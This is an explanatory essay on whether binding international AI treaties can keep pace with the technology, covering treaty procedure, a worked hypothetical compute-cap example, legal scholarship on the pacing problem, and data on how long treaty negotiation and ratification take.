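# Why international AI rules may lag behind the technology, and whether faster rule-making can help

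## The objection and the treaty terms it depends on

The pacing objection is an argument against binding international rules for artificial intelligence (AI). Here, a rule is binding if it creates a duty under international law, which a political promise does not. Proponents of the objection observe that governments take years to negotiate a treaty and bring it into force, while the most capable AI systems change within months. They infer that an AI treaty would be out of date before any state had to obey it. The objection builds on an older and broader claim in technology law, called the pacing problem, that legal rules of every kind change more slowly than technology.

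In steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. Binding international rules take years to make.
2. The features of AI that such rules must name change within months.
3. A rule fixed at signature will therefore fit badly when it takes effect.
4. Methods that let rules change faster do so by weakening the obligation.

The strong form of the conclusion is that binding AI rules are futile. The weaker form is that they might achieve something, but not enough to justify the effort of negotiating and enforcing them.

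Step 3 follows from the previous two only if the rule refers to something that changes. Suppose a treaty forbids states to let an AI system launch a nuclear weapon without a human decision. That rule mentions no model, chip or number, so it would apply equally well to a new generation of models. An article on the law site Just Security argues that most international rules are general enough to cover new technology in this way. For example, the International Court of Justice has affirmed that the ban on the use of force covers all kinds of weapons, whatever technology they use. However, McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, complain that many international AI texts so far consist of broad principles, with little clarity on how anyone would carry them out. A rule precise enough for an inspector to check will usually contain a number or a technical definition,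 which becomes outdated as the technology changes.

Step 4 is needed because states can already update treaty rules without negotiating a new treaty. If those updates left the duty as strong as before, slow treaty-making would matter much less. The argument also depends on an unlisted assumption that a badly fitting rule does too little good to justify itself. This is far from obvious, because a limit that covers only half of the projects it should cover may still be worth having.

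### One set of facts, two conclusions

Even people who think AI moves faster than diplomacy disagree about what to do next. On 6 July 2026, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, opened the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva with a speech largely about speed. *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights* reports him saying that the internet took 15 years to reach a billion people and AI took two, and that companies were deploying the technology faster than even its builders could follow. He concluded that governments should act sooner. A few companies and countries hold most of the computing power, data and talent, and he argued that this concentration becomes more entrenched the longer everyone else waits. He asked for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of evaluating their risks, and hoped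 that people would remember the meeting as the moment "governance began to catch up with the technology".

He could draw on the preliminary assessment that the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, had released on 1 July. According to the summary in *The UN says AI is moving faster than the rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), the panel found that AI capabilities are accelerating faster than any government's ability to understand, test or regulate them. It added that the basic research policymakers would need to write good rules is also lagging. These findings are a reason to hurry, but also a reason to fear that a hurried rule will name the wrong thing.

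The Geneva meeting did not test whether a treaty can keep up with the technology, because nobody there was trying to write one. The Straits Times' *UN chief warns AI is developing faster than rules can keep up*, a Reuters report, says the two days were for discussing how to set rules, and expressly not for forging a treaty. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Dialogue is a yearly platform for discussion that lasts up to two days, excludes military AI and ends in a summary by its two co-chairs. At the second session, in New York in 2027, the co-chairs will seek "common understandings" on priorities among governments, which is still short of a legal text. The meeting still drew more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, according to Stokel-Walker's *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI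 Race?* (2026). Guterres did call for one ban in international law, on weapons that select and kill people without human control, but that subject is outside the Dialogue's remit.

McBride and Thierer also start from rapid change but give the opposite advice. They think it would be foolish for the United States to accept formally binding limits on its AI industry. One of their arguments depends on speed. Inspectors could monitor nuclear weapons, they argue, because the components were scarce, expensive or hard to move. Training a leading AI system is expensive today, but in their view this "is changing rapidly", so what inspectors would monitor may not stay scarce. They mostly argue, though, that rival states would cheat and that neither companies nor governments would grant the access that verification needs. Thierer made a similar argument in an earlier study for the think tank R Street,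 *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, which called bans and pauses largely futile because many nations will not agree to them.

The same is even more true of the US government's position. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, told the Security Council on 23 September 2026 that a global regulator would not secure a prosperous future. In the remarks quoted in MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*, he based this on national sovereignty and freedom to innovate, not on pace. A treaty that could be updated overnight would satisfy neither Kratsios nor McBride and Thierer. The pacing objection is one of several arguments against AI treaties, and answering it would not answer the others.

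Some writers accept the first two steps and still want binding rules. *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an October 2026 column in The Indian Express, argues that a decade-long process that runs on consensus cannot keep pace with a technology whose capabilities shift every few months. Its example is the UN expert group on cyber security, which first met in 2004 and produced its 11 voluntary norms in 2015. The columnist gives up on a single treaty but still recommends binding national law where the leading laboratories operate, mandatory reporting of incidents across borders and, for the most capable systems, a verification regime like that of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities.

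### How a treaty comes to bind a state

The phrase "fixed at signature" in step 3 combines several events that can happen far apart in time. The United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012) sets out the usual sequence.

Negotiation ends with adoption, when the negotiating states settle the treaty's text. Adoption creates no obligations for them under the treaty. States then sign, but for most treaties with many parties, signing does not oblige them to carry out the terms. A signatory must only refrain, in good faith, from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

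A state consents to be bound by a treaty when it ratifies it, which it does by depositing a formal document with the treaty's depositary, often the UN Secretary-General. The national parliament may have to vote first, but its vote alone does not bind the state internationally. States use the time between signing and ratifying to win approval at home and pass the laws they will need, and there is generally no deadline. A state that never signed can usually join in a single step, called accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification.

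Even then the treaty may bind nobody, because it must first enter into force. Its drafters decide how many states, or which ones, must join before that happens. The 1967 refugee protocol needed six states, and the Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court, needed 60. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests requires ratification by every state on a list, so any one of them can hold up the whole treaty. Some treaties allow willing states to apply the rules provisionally before entry into force.

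Once in force, a treaty binds only the states that have consented to it. According to the Korean news site OhmyNews, in *미국과 중국의 위험한 AI 질주... 빅테크들은 속도조절*, the United States signed the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI and human rights in September 2024 but had not ratified it two years later, while the European Union ratified it in May 2026. Signing therefore did not commit the United States to carrying out the convention.

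Changing a treaty normally means repeating much of this process. The parties adopt an amendment, and then each has to ratify it. Depending on the treaty, the amendment may bind every party once it enters into force, or only those that accepted it. Some treaties have a quicker route, by which an amendment takes effect after a set period if no party objects. States cannot use a treaty's amendment clause until the treaty is in force, so if the text needs repair before then, they have to negotiate a separate agreement, as they did in 1994 for Part XI of the 1982 law of the sea convention.

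Soft law, which consists of declarations, principles and codes that states endorse in writing without taking on a legal duty, avoids most of these stages. One example is the declaration from the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, which Mint's *With China and the US locked in an AI race* dismisses as language that countries can sign "without changing a thing". No parliament has to ratify such a text, and no minimum number of states has to join. Someone who accepts the pacing objection can therefore still favour soft international rules on AI.

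### A cap on training compute

A hypothetical rule for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, helps show where the delay causes harm. Developers train such a model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers using a huge body of data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies, such as a duty to notify a regulator or run safety tests. A cap is the strictest version because it forbids any training run above the threshold.

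Compute appeals to drafters partly because anyone who knows the hardware can estimate it in advance. For example, 25,000 chips that each perform 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second together perform 1.25 × 10¹⁹ a second. They reach 10²⁶ FLOP after 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. But compute is only a stand-in for the ability the drafters fear a model will have. They limit compute because they cannot measure that ability before the model exists.

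Caps of this kind have already been written into draft treaties. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is a complete draft, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to stop the race to superhuman AI, has published another. MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* puts best-guess numbers in the treaty text to make it concrete, but notes that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty leaves such details to separate agreements between each country and the IAEA. Putting numbers in the main text matters a good deal for the pacing objection because they are hardest to change there.

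Suppose that states want to prevent anyone from building a model that could guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen. In year 2 of the talks, training such a model takes 10²⁶ FLOP, so they cap training compute at that figure. Suppose also that better methods each year halve the compute needed for the same ability. All these numbers, including the halving rate, are made up.

| Year | Event | Cap in force (FLOP) | Compute needed for the dangerous ability (FLOP) |
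|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Talks begin | None | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| 2 | States adopt the text | None | 10²⁶ |
| 5 | The treaty enters into force | 10²⁶ | 1.25 × 10²⁵ |
| 6 | Parties adopt an amendment with a lower cap | 10²⁶ | 6.25 × 10²⁴ |
| 9 | The amendment enters into force | 6.25 × 10²⁴ | 7.8 × 10²³ |

The cap is eight times too high on the day it takes effect. In general, if *d* is the time between choosing the number and its taking effect, and *h* is the time in which the required compute halves, the cap starts out too high by a factor of 2^(*d*/*h*). Here *d* is three years and *h* is one year, so the factor is 2³. If the required compute halved every three years instead, the factor would be only 2 for the same treaty. The size of the error therefore depends on both the speed of diplomacy and the speed of AI progress.

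Drafters could also anticipate the problem by setting a cap that halves each year. Step 3 is much weaker against such a rule, but the drafters would have to guess the rate, and a cap that fell too fast would outlaw harmless models.

### Late, outdated, or stuck

Critics who call a treaty "too slow" may have any of three complaints in mind, and the invented cap runs into all of them.

One problem is that the rule arrives late. No cap applies from year 0 to year 5, so a developer may lawfully train a model with ten times the compute that the treaty will later allow. If copies of that model are already in circulation when the treaty enters into force, they will stay there. This would be true even if AI research stood still and 10²⁶ remained the right cap. The talks on autonomous weapons are a real case of lateness, since there was no rule to go out of date. *Security Governance Challenge of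 Emerging Technology* recounts that after eight years of discussion under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, governments meeting in December 2021 had found virtually no common ground and barely managed to agree on ten more days of talks.

A different complaint is that the rule is already outdated when it arrives. In year 5, a developer can legally build the feared model with an eighth of the permitted compute. The rule can also be too strict. If vaccines and screening improved enough to make the pathogen manageable, the cap would forbid work that no longer threatened anyone. Faster talks would reduce this problem, and so would a better choice of what the rule limits, though that choice would not make the rule arrive any sooner.

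The last complaint is that states cannot change the rule afterwards. In the example, they notice the error within a year, but the correction does not arrive until year 9, when it is again eight times too high. If the amendment binds only the parties that accept it, some will be under the new cap and others under the old one, and developers will have a reason to train where the old one applies. This complaint is easily confused with the previous one. For example, TRT World's *The limits of global AI control* warns, in a passage on national legislation, that rules written into statute may be "outdated before they are applied", and then recommends rolling standards and streamlined amendment, which mainly address rules that are hard to change.

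Quick revision would help the invented treaty a great deal. If a technical body could reset the cap and have the new figure apply three months later, *d* would fall to a quarter of a year and the cap would start out about 19 per cent too high instead of 700 per cent. But the first cap would still arrive in year 5. A government that ratified a limit of 10²⁶ might also be bound by a much lower one that it had voted against, or might insist on a right to refuse it. Step 4 of the objection is that states will demand this right, and that a limit they can refuse would hardly constrain them.

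## The idea that law lags technology, and its critics

The first two steps of the pacing objection restate a claim that people made about factories long before AI. In *Social Change* (1922), the American sociologist William Ogburn distinguished material things, such as machines, from the customs and laws by which people adjust to them. He proposed that material things usually change first, and he called the delay before customs and laws adjust "cultural lag". One of his main examples was industrial accidents. Machinery injured American workers for decades before the states set up compensation schemes, and until then an injured worker had to sue under liability rules that favored employers. Calling this a lag, though, requires some idea of when the law should have changed. The example is persuasive because few people now defend the old liability rules, but in a live dispute about technology,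 people often disagree about whether the old rule is still suitable.

In *The Laws of Disruption* (2009), Larry Downes, an American writer on business and technology, argued that the gap between law and technology widens because technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change only incrementally. His evidence for exponential change was Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. For the legal side, he described disputes over matters such as privacy and copyright. These two kinds of evidence have no common unit, so doubling a chip's speed does not make fraud law work half as well. The doubling matters mainly for rules like the hypothetical compute cap.

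The name "pacing problem" owes much to a 2011 volume edited by Gary Marchant, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. Marchant argued that the gap exists because many laws assume that technology stands still, and because legislatures, agencies and courts are themselves getting slower. In his biotechnology example, as Dickinson summarises it in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), the capacity to process DNA grew so fast that regulators had to apply outdated statutes or improvise with guidance. Dickinson also cites Thomas McGarity's 1992 account of "ossification" in US federal agencies, where mandatory analyses and the threat of lawsuits made new rules so laborious that agencies began to avoid writing them. This supports Marchant's claim that institutions are slowing, but only for US administrative procedure, and treaty-making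 has different delays.

### Four things that go wrong

Lyria Bennett Moses, a law scholar at the University of New South Wales, thought that writers used the image of a race between law and technology without asking why it fitted. The image treats the two as objects, each at some measurable stage of progress. In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), she argued that a new technology lets people do things they could not do before, and that this often causes no legal trouble. The electric can opener, for example, needed no new law. She sorted the legal problems that do arise into four kinds.

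New conduct may sometimes need a rule of its own, just as railways created a need for railway law. An AI example is building a system that people cannot control or contain. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, considers the lack of red lines against such systems the main gap in global AI governance. Governments never wrote a rule for this conduct, so there is no old rule to go out of date.

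New technology sometimes makes it unclear how an existing rule applies. Before in vitro fertilisation, the woman who supplied the egg was always the woman who gave birth. Now they can be different people, and the word "mother" could refer to either. Generative AI makes the word "author" ambiguous in a similar way. If someone types a one-line request and a model produces a picture, the author might be the user, the developer or nobody. Bennett Moses noted this ambiguity in computer-generated works in 2007. A legislature or court can settle it by choosing an answer, and that answer may last no matter how quickly the pictures improve.

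A rule can also cover too much or too little for its purpose. Chesterman gives an example of each. Many countries make it an offence to leave a car unattended, which, read literally, applies to a driverless car that is working properly. Maritime law long defined a ship as a "manned" vessel, which excludes a crewless ship that could sink another just as easily. The hypothetical compute cap also came to cover too little.

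Finally, the reason for a rule may disappear. An 1872 California law presumed that a husband who lived with his wife was the father of her child unless he was impotent. This made some sense when nobody could test paternity. In 1980 the state changed the rule to allow blood tests. AI could do the same to limits on how long a lorry driver may work, which exist because tired people crash. Software does not get tired, so applying the limit to a driverless lorry would cost money without protecting anyone. Bennett Moses also includes rules that have become too expensive to enforce, such as speed limits when drivers buy radar detectors to avoid speed traps.

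Not all of these problems depend on speed. The authorship question and the driving-hours rule each need one sensible decision, while the compute cap needs a new one every year or so. Anyone who argues against a treaty because AI changes quickly therefore has to show that the treaty's rules, like the cap, would need frequent updating.

### The case against the race metaphor

Oliver Wendell Holmes, the American judge, used to mock a Vermont justice of the peace who could not decide a case about a butter churn because he could find no law about churns. Bennett Moses retells the story to argue that existing law often deals with an invention without controversy.

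Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, argues that the law of contract, negligence and fraud covers new devices without amendment because it concerns relationships between people. One of his footnotes contains a good example, although he cites it for another purpose. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, without needing a new statute about AI, interpreted that duty as ruling out AI models too opaque to produce specific reasons.

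Dickinson accepts that the pacing problem exists and thinks it leaves legislators to choose between acting without the facts and doing nothing. He concludes that they should write fewer rules about particular technologies and let judges extend existing law case by case. This advice is hard to apply to treaties. A national court can hear a fraud claim without the defendant's consent, but the International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. International law has general duties, such as those on the use of force that the Just Security article pointed out, but it has far fewer judges with the power to apply them to something new.

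Even national courts can take a long time to settle what a law means. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 was aimed at people who broke into sensitive computer systems, and in 1996 Congress extended it to practically every computer connected to the internet. Federal courts disagreed for decades over whether someone with permission to use a computer broke the law by using it for a forbidden purpose. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled, by six votes to three, that they did not. Dickinson presents the episode as a warning about technology-specific statutes, but it is at least as good a warning about broad wording whose meaning is unclear until a court rules on it.

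Meg Leta Jones argues in *Does Technology Drive Law?* (2017) that the pacing problem is a form of technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and society adjusts afterwards. If a technology's features drove the law, old rules should fail and new ones follow in the same sequence wherever people adopt it. She tested this against the history of the printing press, cameras, computers, the internet and drones, and found that responses to the same technology varied a great deal between places and periods.

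Sometimes the law comes first and changes which technology people use. Bennett Moses reports that in 1890 only 16,287 of 94,787 new American freight cars had train brakes, although the brakes existed and too many railway workers were dying. The railways had little incentive to fit them because the courts treated workers as having accepted the risks of the job. In 1893 Congress made such safety equipment compulsory and took that defence away from employers who did not install it.

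Governments can influence the pace of AI too. Chesterman notes that US export controls on advanced chips have constrained access to the computing power that frontier systems need. The compute cap calculation took the speed of AI as given, so it left out any effect the treaty itself might have on that speed. However, Jones's comparison does not show that legislators are quick, since a country free to choose its own response to drones could still choose it five years late.

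Some of the delay is deliberate. Fairfield says in *Runaway Technology* that lawyers and judges often wait years for a technology to mature because they think a premature rule would be a mistake. This is one side of a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, governments can change its course fairly easily but do not know what harm it will do, and by the time they know, changing its course is expensive. Waiting is reasonable if the harm will be gradual and reversible, but it is a bad choice if a single early mistake could be catastrophic.

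States also have self-interested reasons to wait. Chesterman observes that in the UN talks on autonomous weapons, governments tended to be less willing to accept even non-binding commitments the more capable they were of deploying such weapons. A faster procedure would not have made those governments agree to a treaty they did not want.

Fairfield's harshest charge is that the claim that law cannot keep up is "propaganda advanced by technology companies eager to avoid legal responsibility". He adds that many countries outside the United States regulate new technology perfectly well. Jones recalls a workshop on autonomous systems in Washington in January 2016 at which industry representatives stressed that ordinary cars already had cruise control and could park themselves, implying that driverless cars were nothing new and had little need for new rules. At other times, she remarks, people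 hear that a technology is too innovative to regulate in advance. These two premises contradict each other, but both lead to the absence of regulation.

The charge has some force against writers who treat rapid change as reason enough for light regulation. A 2018 essay, *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism*, describes the pacing problem as "the great equalizer" in policy debates because it forces governments to rethink how they regulate. Dickinson endorses what Adam Thierer calls "permissionless innovation", under which people may use a new technology until it demonstrably causes harm. But a claim can be useful to companies and still be true. Guterres said much the same about the speed of AI to argue for more regulation.

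### What a general rule gives up

Bennett Moses thinks that drafters who use general wording to keep rules from becoming outdated soon face another problem, because very general rules give little practical guidance. In her example, a rule that every car must have anti-lock brakes would exclude any better brake invented later. A rule that every car must stop from a given speed within a given distance on a wet road would allow any kind of brake, but it would still exclude a future car that had poor brakes and bounced harmlessly off whatever it hit. A rule about harmful collisions would allow that car. The most general rule, a duty to act so as to preserve human life, would never become obsolete, but it would give a car manufacturer almost no guidance on what to build. She advises writing each rule at the most general level at which it still works in practice, which she thinks is quite high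 for some subjects, such as limits on market power.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" as an example of a high-level principle. This principle would still apply however training methods changed, but two governments could disagree in good faith about whether a laboratory had complied with it.

Dickinson quotes the legal economist Louis Kaplow, who pointed out that precise rules take more work to write, because someone must settle their content in advance, while general standards take more work to apply. Montana, for example, used a general standard of reasonable driving instead of a numerical speed limit from 1995 to 1998, when its supreme court found the wording too vague. Under a treaty, rival governments would have to work out what a vague standard means, usually without a court that all of them must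 obey. Treaty drafters therefore have a stronger reason than national legislators to put up with numerical limits.

Bennett Moses's own solution is for the legislature to set a fairly general goal, an expert agency to write and revise the details, and judges to interpret unclear wording in light of its purpose. She relied partly on the *Chevron* doctrine, under which American courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, but the Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in 2024. Agencies may also be too slow to use their powers, as Dickinson argues in discussing ossification.

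European experience gives some reason for the same worry. Network Law Review's *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* scored eight EU digital laws adopted between 2022 and 2024 against fourteen criteria of adaptivity. The laws contained review clauses, monitoring duties and powers to adopt further rules, but the analysis found little capacity to act on what officials learned. Writing a power of revision into a law or treaty is easier than using it well, and Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser (2026), in *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, suggest that regulators may have to rebuild their own processes around constant observation and adjustment.

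### Regulating the change instead of the machine

In *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025), Matthijs Maas, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, recommends that regulators focus less on the technology itself and more on how AI changes what people do and how they treat one another. He had set out this approach earlier in *Aligning AI Regulation to Sociotechnical Change* (2021), where he described existing regulation as split between focusing on individual AI applications and focusing on separate fields of law.

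*A Review of Matthijs M. Maas' Book, Architectures of Global AI Governance* (Rayón-Viña, 2026) explains how Maas divides AI into four layers. Computational techniques produce capabilities, people use these capabilities in applications, and the applications have impacts on behaviour, social relations and power. In lending, a neural network (the technique) might predict who will repay (the capability), a lender might use the predictions to decide on loans (the application), and people might lose access to credit without learning why (the impact). A rule about neural networks would not cover the next technique. American lenders' duty to give reasons concerns the decision and its effect on the applicant, which helps explain why a law from the 1970s could still apply.

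Maas then asks what kind of problem the change creates. He distinguishes ethical challenges, security threats, physical safety risks, structural changes in society, benefits that states could share, and disruption of governance itself. The answer should guide the choice of legal tool, which might be testing before release for a safety risk or joint funding for a shared benefit.

In *Infrequently asked questions about my new book 'Architectures of Global AI Governance'*, Maas uses the American thresholds for what counted as a supercomputer to illustrate what happens to rules about the machine itself. The government revised them six times, from 195 million theoretical operations per second in 1991 to 85,000 million by 2001, an increase of more than 400 times. The thresholds went out of date very quickly, but a single government controlled them and was evidently able to keep revising them.

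Maas's approach is harder to apply to dangers that regulators must prevent before anyone has seen them. According to Chesterman, Maas doubts that bans on AI techniques would work for the most advanced systems, and prefers to focus on capabilities. The invented treaty would then forbid models that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, regardless of how much compute was used to train them. Such a rule would not need a new compute threshold each year. But regulators would again face the difficulty of measuring an ability before the model exists, and inspectors who wait to see the effects on society will sometimes be too late to prevent harm.

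Both reviewers think the book says too little about who would do all this. Rayón-Viña doubts that many public administrations have the staff or coordination to analyse social change in this way, and she finds little on who would pay for the work. She also asks why those who benefit from opacity or rapid change would accept restraint.

Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore who worked on the UN's 2024 report on AI governance, makes a related complaint about the word "we", which he found more than 400 times in the text. He argues that it hides the difference between people who want AI governance and those with the power to create it. A few companies decide what to build, how fast, and when to release it. When UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact in 2024, they committed to keeping their digital laws consistent with international human rights law, but only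 "called on" technology companies to respect human rights. Maas replies to doubts about international governance that it need not be one comprehensive treaty, and that the political conditions for regulating technology have shifted abruptly before. That is fair, but it relies on the hope that political conditions will shift again. A better choice of target would make a treaty last longer, but it would not give governments any new reason to bind their own companies.

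## How long treaties take, stage by stage

The claim that treaties take years combines four separate stages. States first argue about whether to authorize negotiations. They then draft the text, ratify it and, if it later proves wrong, amend it. The first three stages all delay an AI rule, but only the time after drafters settle its content can make it outdated by the time it takes effect.

The table dates the first three waits for five slow cases, with the years since the previous step in brackets.

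| Subject | First proposed | Formal talks on a binding text | Adopted | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test ban | 1954 | 1994 (40) | 1996 (2) | Not yet |
| Patent formalities | 1983 | 1998 (15) | 2000 (2) | 2005 (5) |
| Books for blind readers | 1985 | 2009 (24) | 2013 (4) | 2016 (3) |
| Marine life on the high seas | 2004 | 2015 (11) | 2023 (8) | 2026 (3) |
| Autonomous weapons | 2013 | Not by November 2026 | – | – |

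These cases are not a fair sample of treaties, but in all four that produced a text, states spent longer getting to formal talks than on the talks themselves.

### Getting a mandate

First proposals are hard to date, and none of the datasets discussed below covers this stage, but individual cases help explain the delays. *An analysis of stagnation in multilateral law-making* (Kravik, 2021) describes a working group that the UN General Assembly set up in 2004 to consider whether the high seas needed a new agreement on marine life. By 2011 the European Union and the G77 group of developing countries wanted a binding treaty. The United States, Japan, Canada, Iceland and Russia did not, so the group recommended only a process that might lead to one. In 2015 the United States, Japan and Russia again tried to keep the word "binding" out of the recommendation, but this time they gave way. Much of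 the eleven-year delay therefore came from disagreement over whether states would be bound at all, which better drafting methods could not have settled.

The talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have stalled over the same question. The parties to the CCW, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, set up an expert group in 2016. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the group had reached consensus on elements of a possible agreement before the CCW's review conference in November 2026, but had not decided whether it should be binding. In October, 163 states had supported a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for negotiations, according to a Red Cross statement in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of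 binding treaty* (2026).

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference start negotiating rules. But the CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision, according to Mint's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) names Russia, the United States and Israel as the main opponents of a binding result. Early on 21 November the parties compromised, giving the expert group two years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol.

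Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", though she noted that Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding agreement by the end of 2026. But the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that the conference had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules.

Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, complained that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy" and that diplomats are very slow. That is a little unfair to them, since the experts had already agreed on some of the substance and, according to campaigners, most countries supported work towards a treaty. Under majority voting, the conference could probably have opened negotiations that week.

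States can also get around a consensus rule by negotiating elsewhere. In November 2006 the CCW's parties failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. A group of states started separate talks and adopted a ban in 2008. But Kravik points out that China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States stayed away, and that countries outside the talks held around 90 per cent of the world's stockpile. An AI treaty made this way could be quick but leave out the countries where the leading laboratories work.

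### Drafting the text

Once states have agreed to write a treaty, they often write it fairly quickly. Around 2010, members of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) were debating a treaty on copyright exceptions for blind readers. The US government preferred a non-binding recommendation, partly because it thought a treaty would take a very long time to negotiate, ratify and implement. Knowledge Ecology International (KEI), an advocacy group that supported the treaty, responded by timing past negotiations, mostly on intellectual property. Its list has 16 entries, one of which covers two treaties negotiated together. All 16 took less than four years, and nine took less than two.

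These numbers make treaty-making look a little faster than it was. Five of the entries, including a World Health Organization strategy, are not treaties. Of the remaining eleven, five took less than two years. KEI also lists TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, as taking three and a half years, but the dates it gives, April 1989 and December 1993, are more than four and a half years apart.

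Trade agreements provide a larger sample. In *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, Moser and Rose studied 88 regional agreements from 1988 to 2009. They searched news archives for the dates when governments announced they would negotiate and when they reached a deal. The average gap was 28 months.

They then used a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how a feature of the talks affects the chance that unfinished talks will conclude at any given time. The coefficient on the logarithm of the number of parties was −0.642, so doubling the number of parties multiplies that chance by 2^(−0.642), or about 0.64. Talks between countries in different regions were about half as likely to conclude at any given time as talks within one region. Richer countries and those more open to trade finished sooner.

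World trade rounds have also tended to take longer with more participants, although there have been very few rounds. The 23 participants in the 1947 round reached a deal in six months. The Uruguay Round, with 123 participants, took 91 months, and the Doha Round, with 153, was still unfinished after more than ten years when Moser and Rose wrote in 2012. The later rounds also covered harder subjects than tariffs, so the number of participants does not explain the whole difference.

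On this evidence, a few AI powers could probably write a treaty faster than the whole UN membership. But an AI treaty may take longer than 28 months, because trade agreements give each government new markets in return for its concessions, while a cap on training compute would mainly restrict each government's own companies.

### Start dates and failed talks

How long a treaty takes depends heavily on when the count starts. KEI traces the idea of the treaty for blind readers to 1985, when Wanda Noel, an expert for WIPO and UNESCO, proposed it. Brazil, Ecuador and Paraguay formally tabled a draft in May 2009, and states adopted the treaty in Marrakesh in June 2013. The treaty therefore took 28 years counting from Noel's proposal, or four counting from the formal draft.

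The Patent Law Treaty, which deals with the formalities of patent applications, is an even more extreme case. KEI puts it in the group that took one to two years, because a new committee started work in 1998 and states adopted the text in 2000. But WIPO had proposed such a treaty in 1983, 17 years before adoption, and experts worked on a more ambitious version from 1984 to 1990 before the effort stalled. Counting from 1998 helps estimate how fast states can write a text once they want one, but counting from 1983 is the better guide to when a newly proposed AI treaty would arrive.

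Another bias comes from leaving out negotiations that fail. KEI listed only successful negotiations, and Moser and Rose included only signed agreements. Kravik describes several efforts that would never appear in such a list. For example, a UN General Assembly committee started work on a comprehensive convention against terrorism in 2000 and was still deadlocked when he wrote in 2021. An effort to strengthen the law on detention in civil wars began in 2011. By 2015 it was no longer meant to produce binding rules, and it ended without any result in 2018.

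An average based only on adopted treaties leaves out negotiations that haven't finished. Suppose ten negotiations begin in the same year. Six produce a treaty after three years, and the other four are still going after 20. The average for the adopted treaties is three years, but a government deciding whether to start an eleventh negotiation should also consider the four that produced no treaty in 20 years. A Cox model can account for unfinished talks by recording how long they have lasted so far, but Moser and Rose's sample included no unfinished talks.

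### From adoption to entry into force

Better data exist for this stage because the dates are on record. KEI compiled them for 50 agreements. The 29 on intellectual property took a mean of 4.13 years and a median of 3.56 years to enter into force. For the 21 others, the median was only 1.86 years, but a few very slow treaties pulled the mean up to 3.42. One of them looks slow only because KEI's table wrongly has the 1997 ban on landmines entering into force in March 2009 instead of 1999. With the right date, the mean falls to about 2.9 years.

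The averages also omit four agreements that were not yet in force when KEI compiled the table. One was a 2005 convention on agreements about which court should hear a dispute. It needed only two parties to enter into force, but this took more than ten years, until October 2015.

In KEI's data, the number of ratifications a treaty requires explains little of the delay before it enters into force. The UN climate convention needed 50 and took less than two years, while a 1973 agreement on classifying the images in trademarks needed five and took twelve years. How much governments care about the subject seems to matter more.

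Korula's *Post-Negotiation Impasses in the Environmental Domain* (1992) measured how long 61 environmental treaties from 1972 to 1992 took, after adoption, to come into effect for each of 31 European parties, including the European Community. The overall average was 4.16 years, and the averages for individual parties ranged from 3.0 to about 6.5. An earlier study of 33 agreements over seven decades had found 5.8 years.

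The one-party states of Eastern Europe took an average of 4.13 years to ratify, close to the 4.25 years for members of the European Community. Korula had expected their speed to differ from that of Western democracies, since they had no real parliamentary debate to slow them down. She suggested that rival interests within the Eastern bureaucracies caused as much delay as parliaments did in the West. The Nordic countries were faster than the rest of Europe, but only by about ten months.

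Her sample has the same bias towards success. She left out the 1982 law of the sea convention because it was not yet in force, and averaged each country's time only over the treaties it had accepted.

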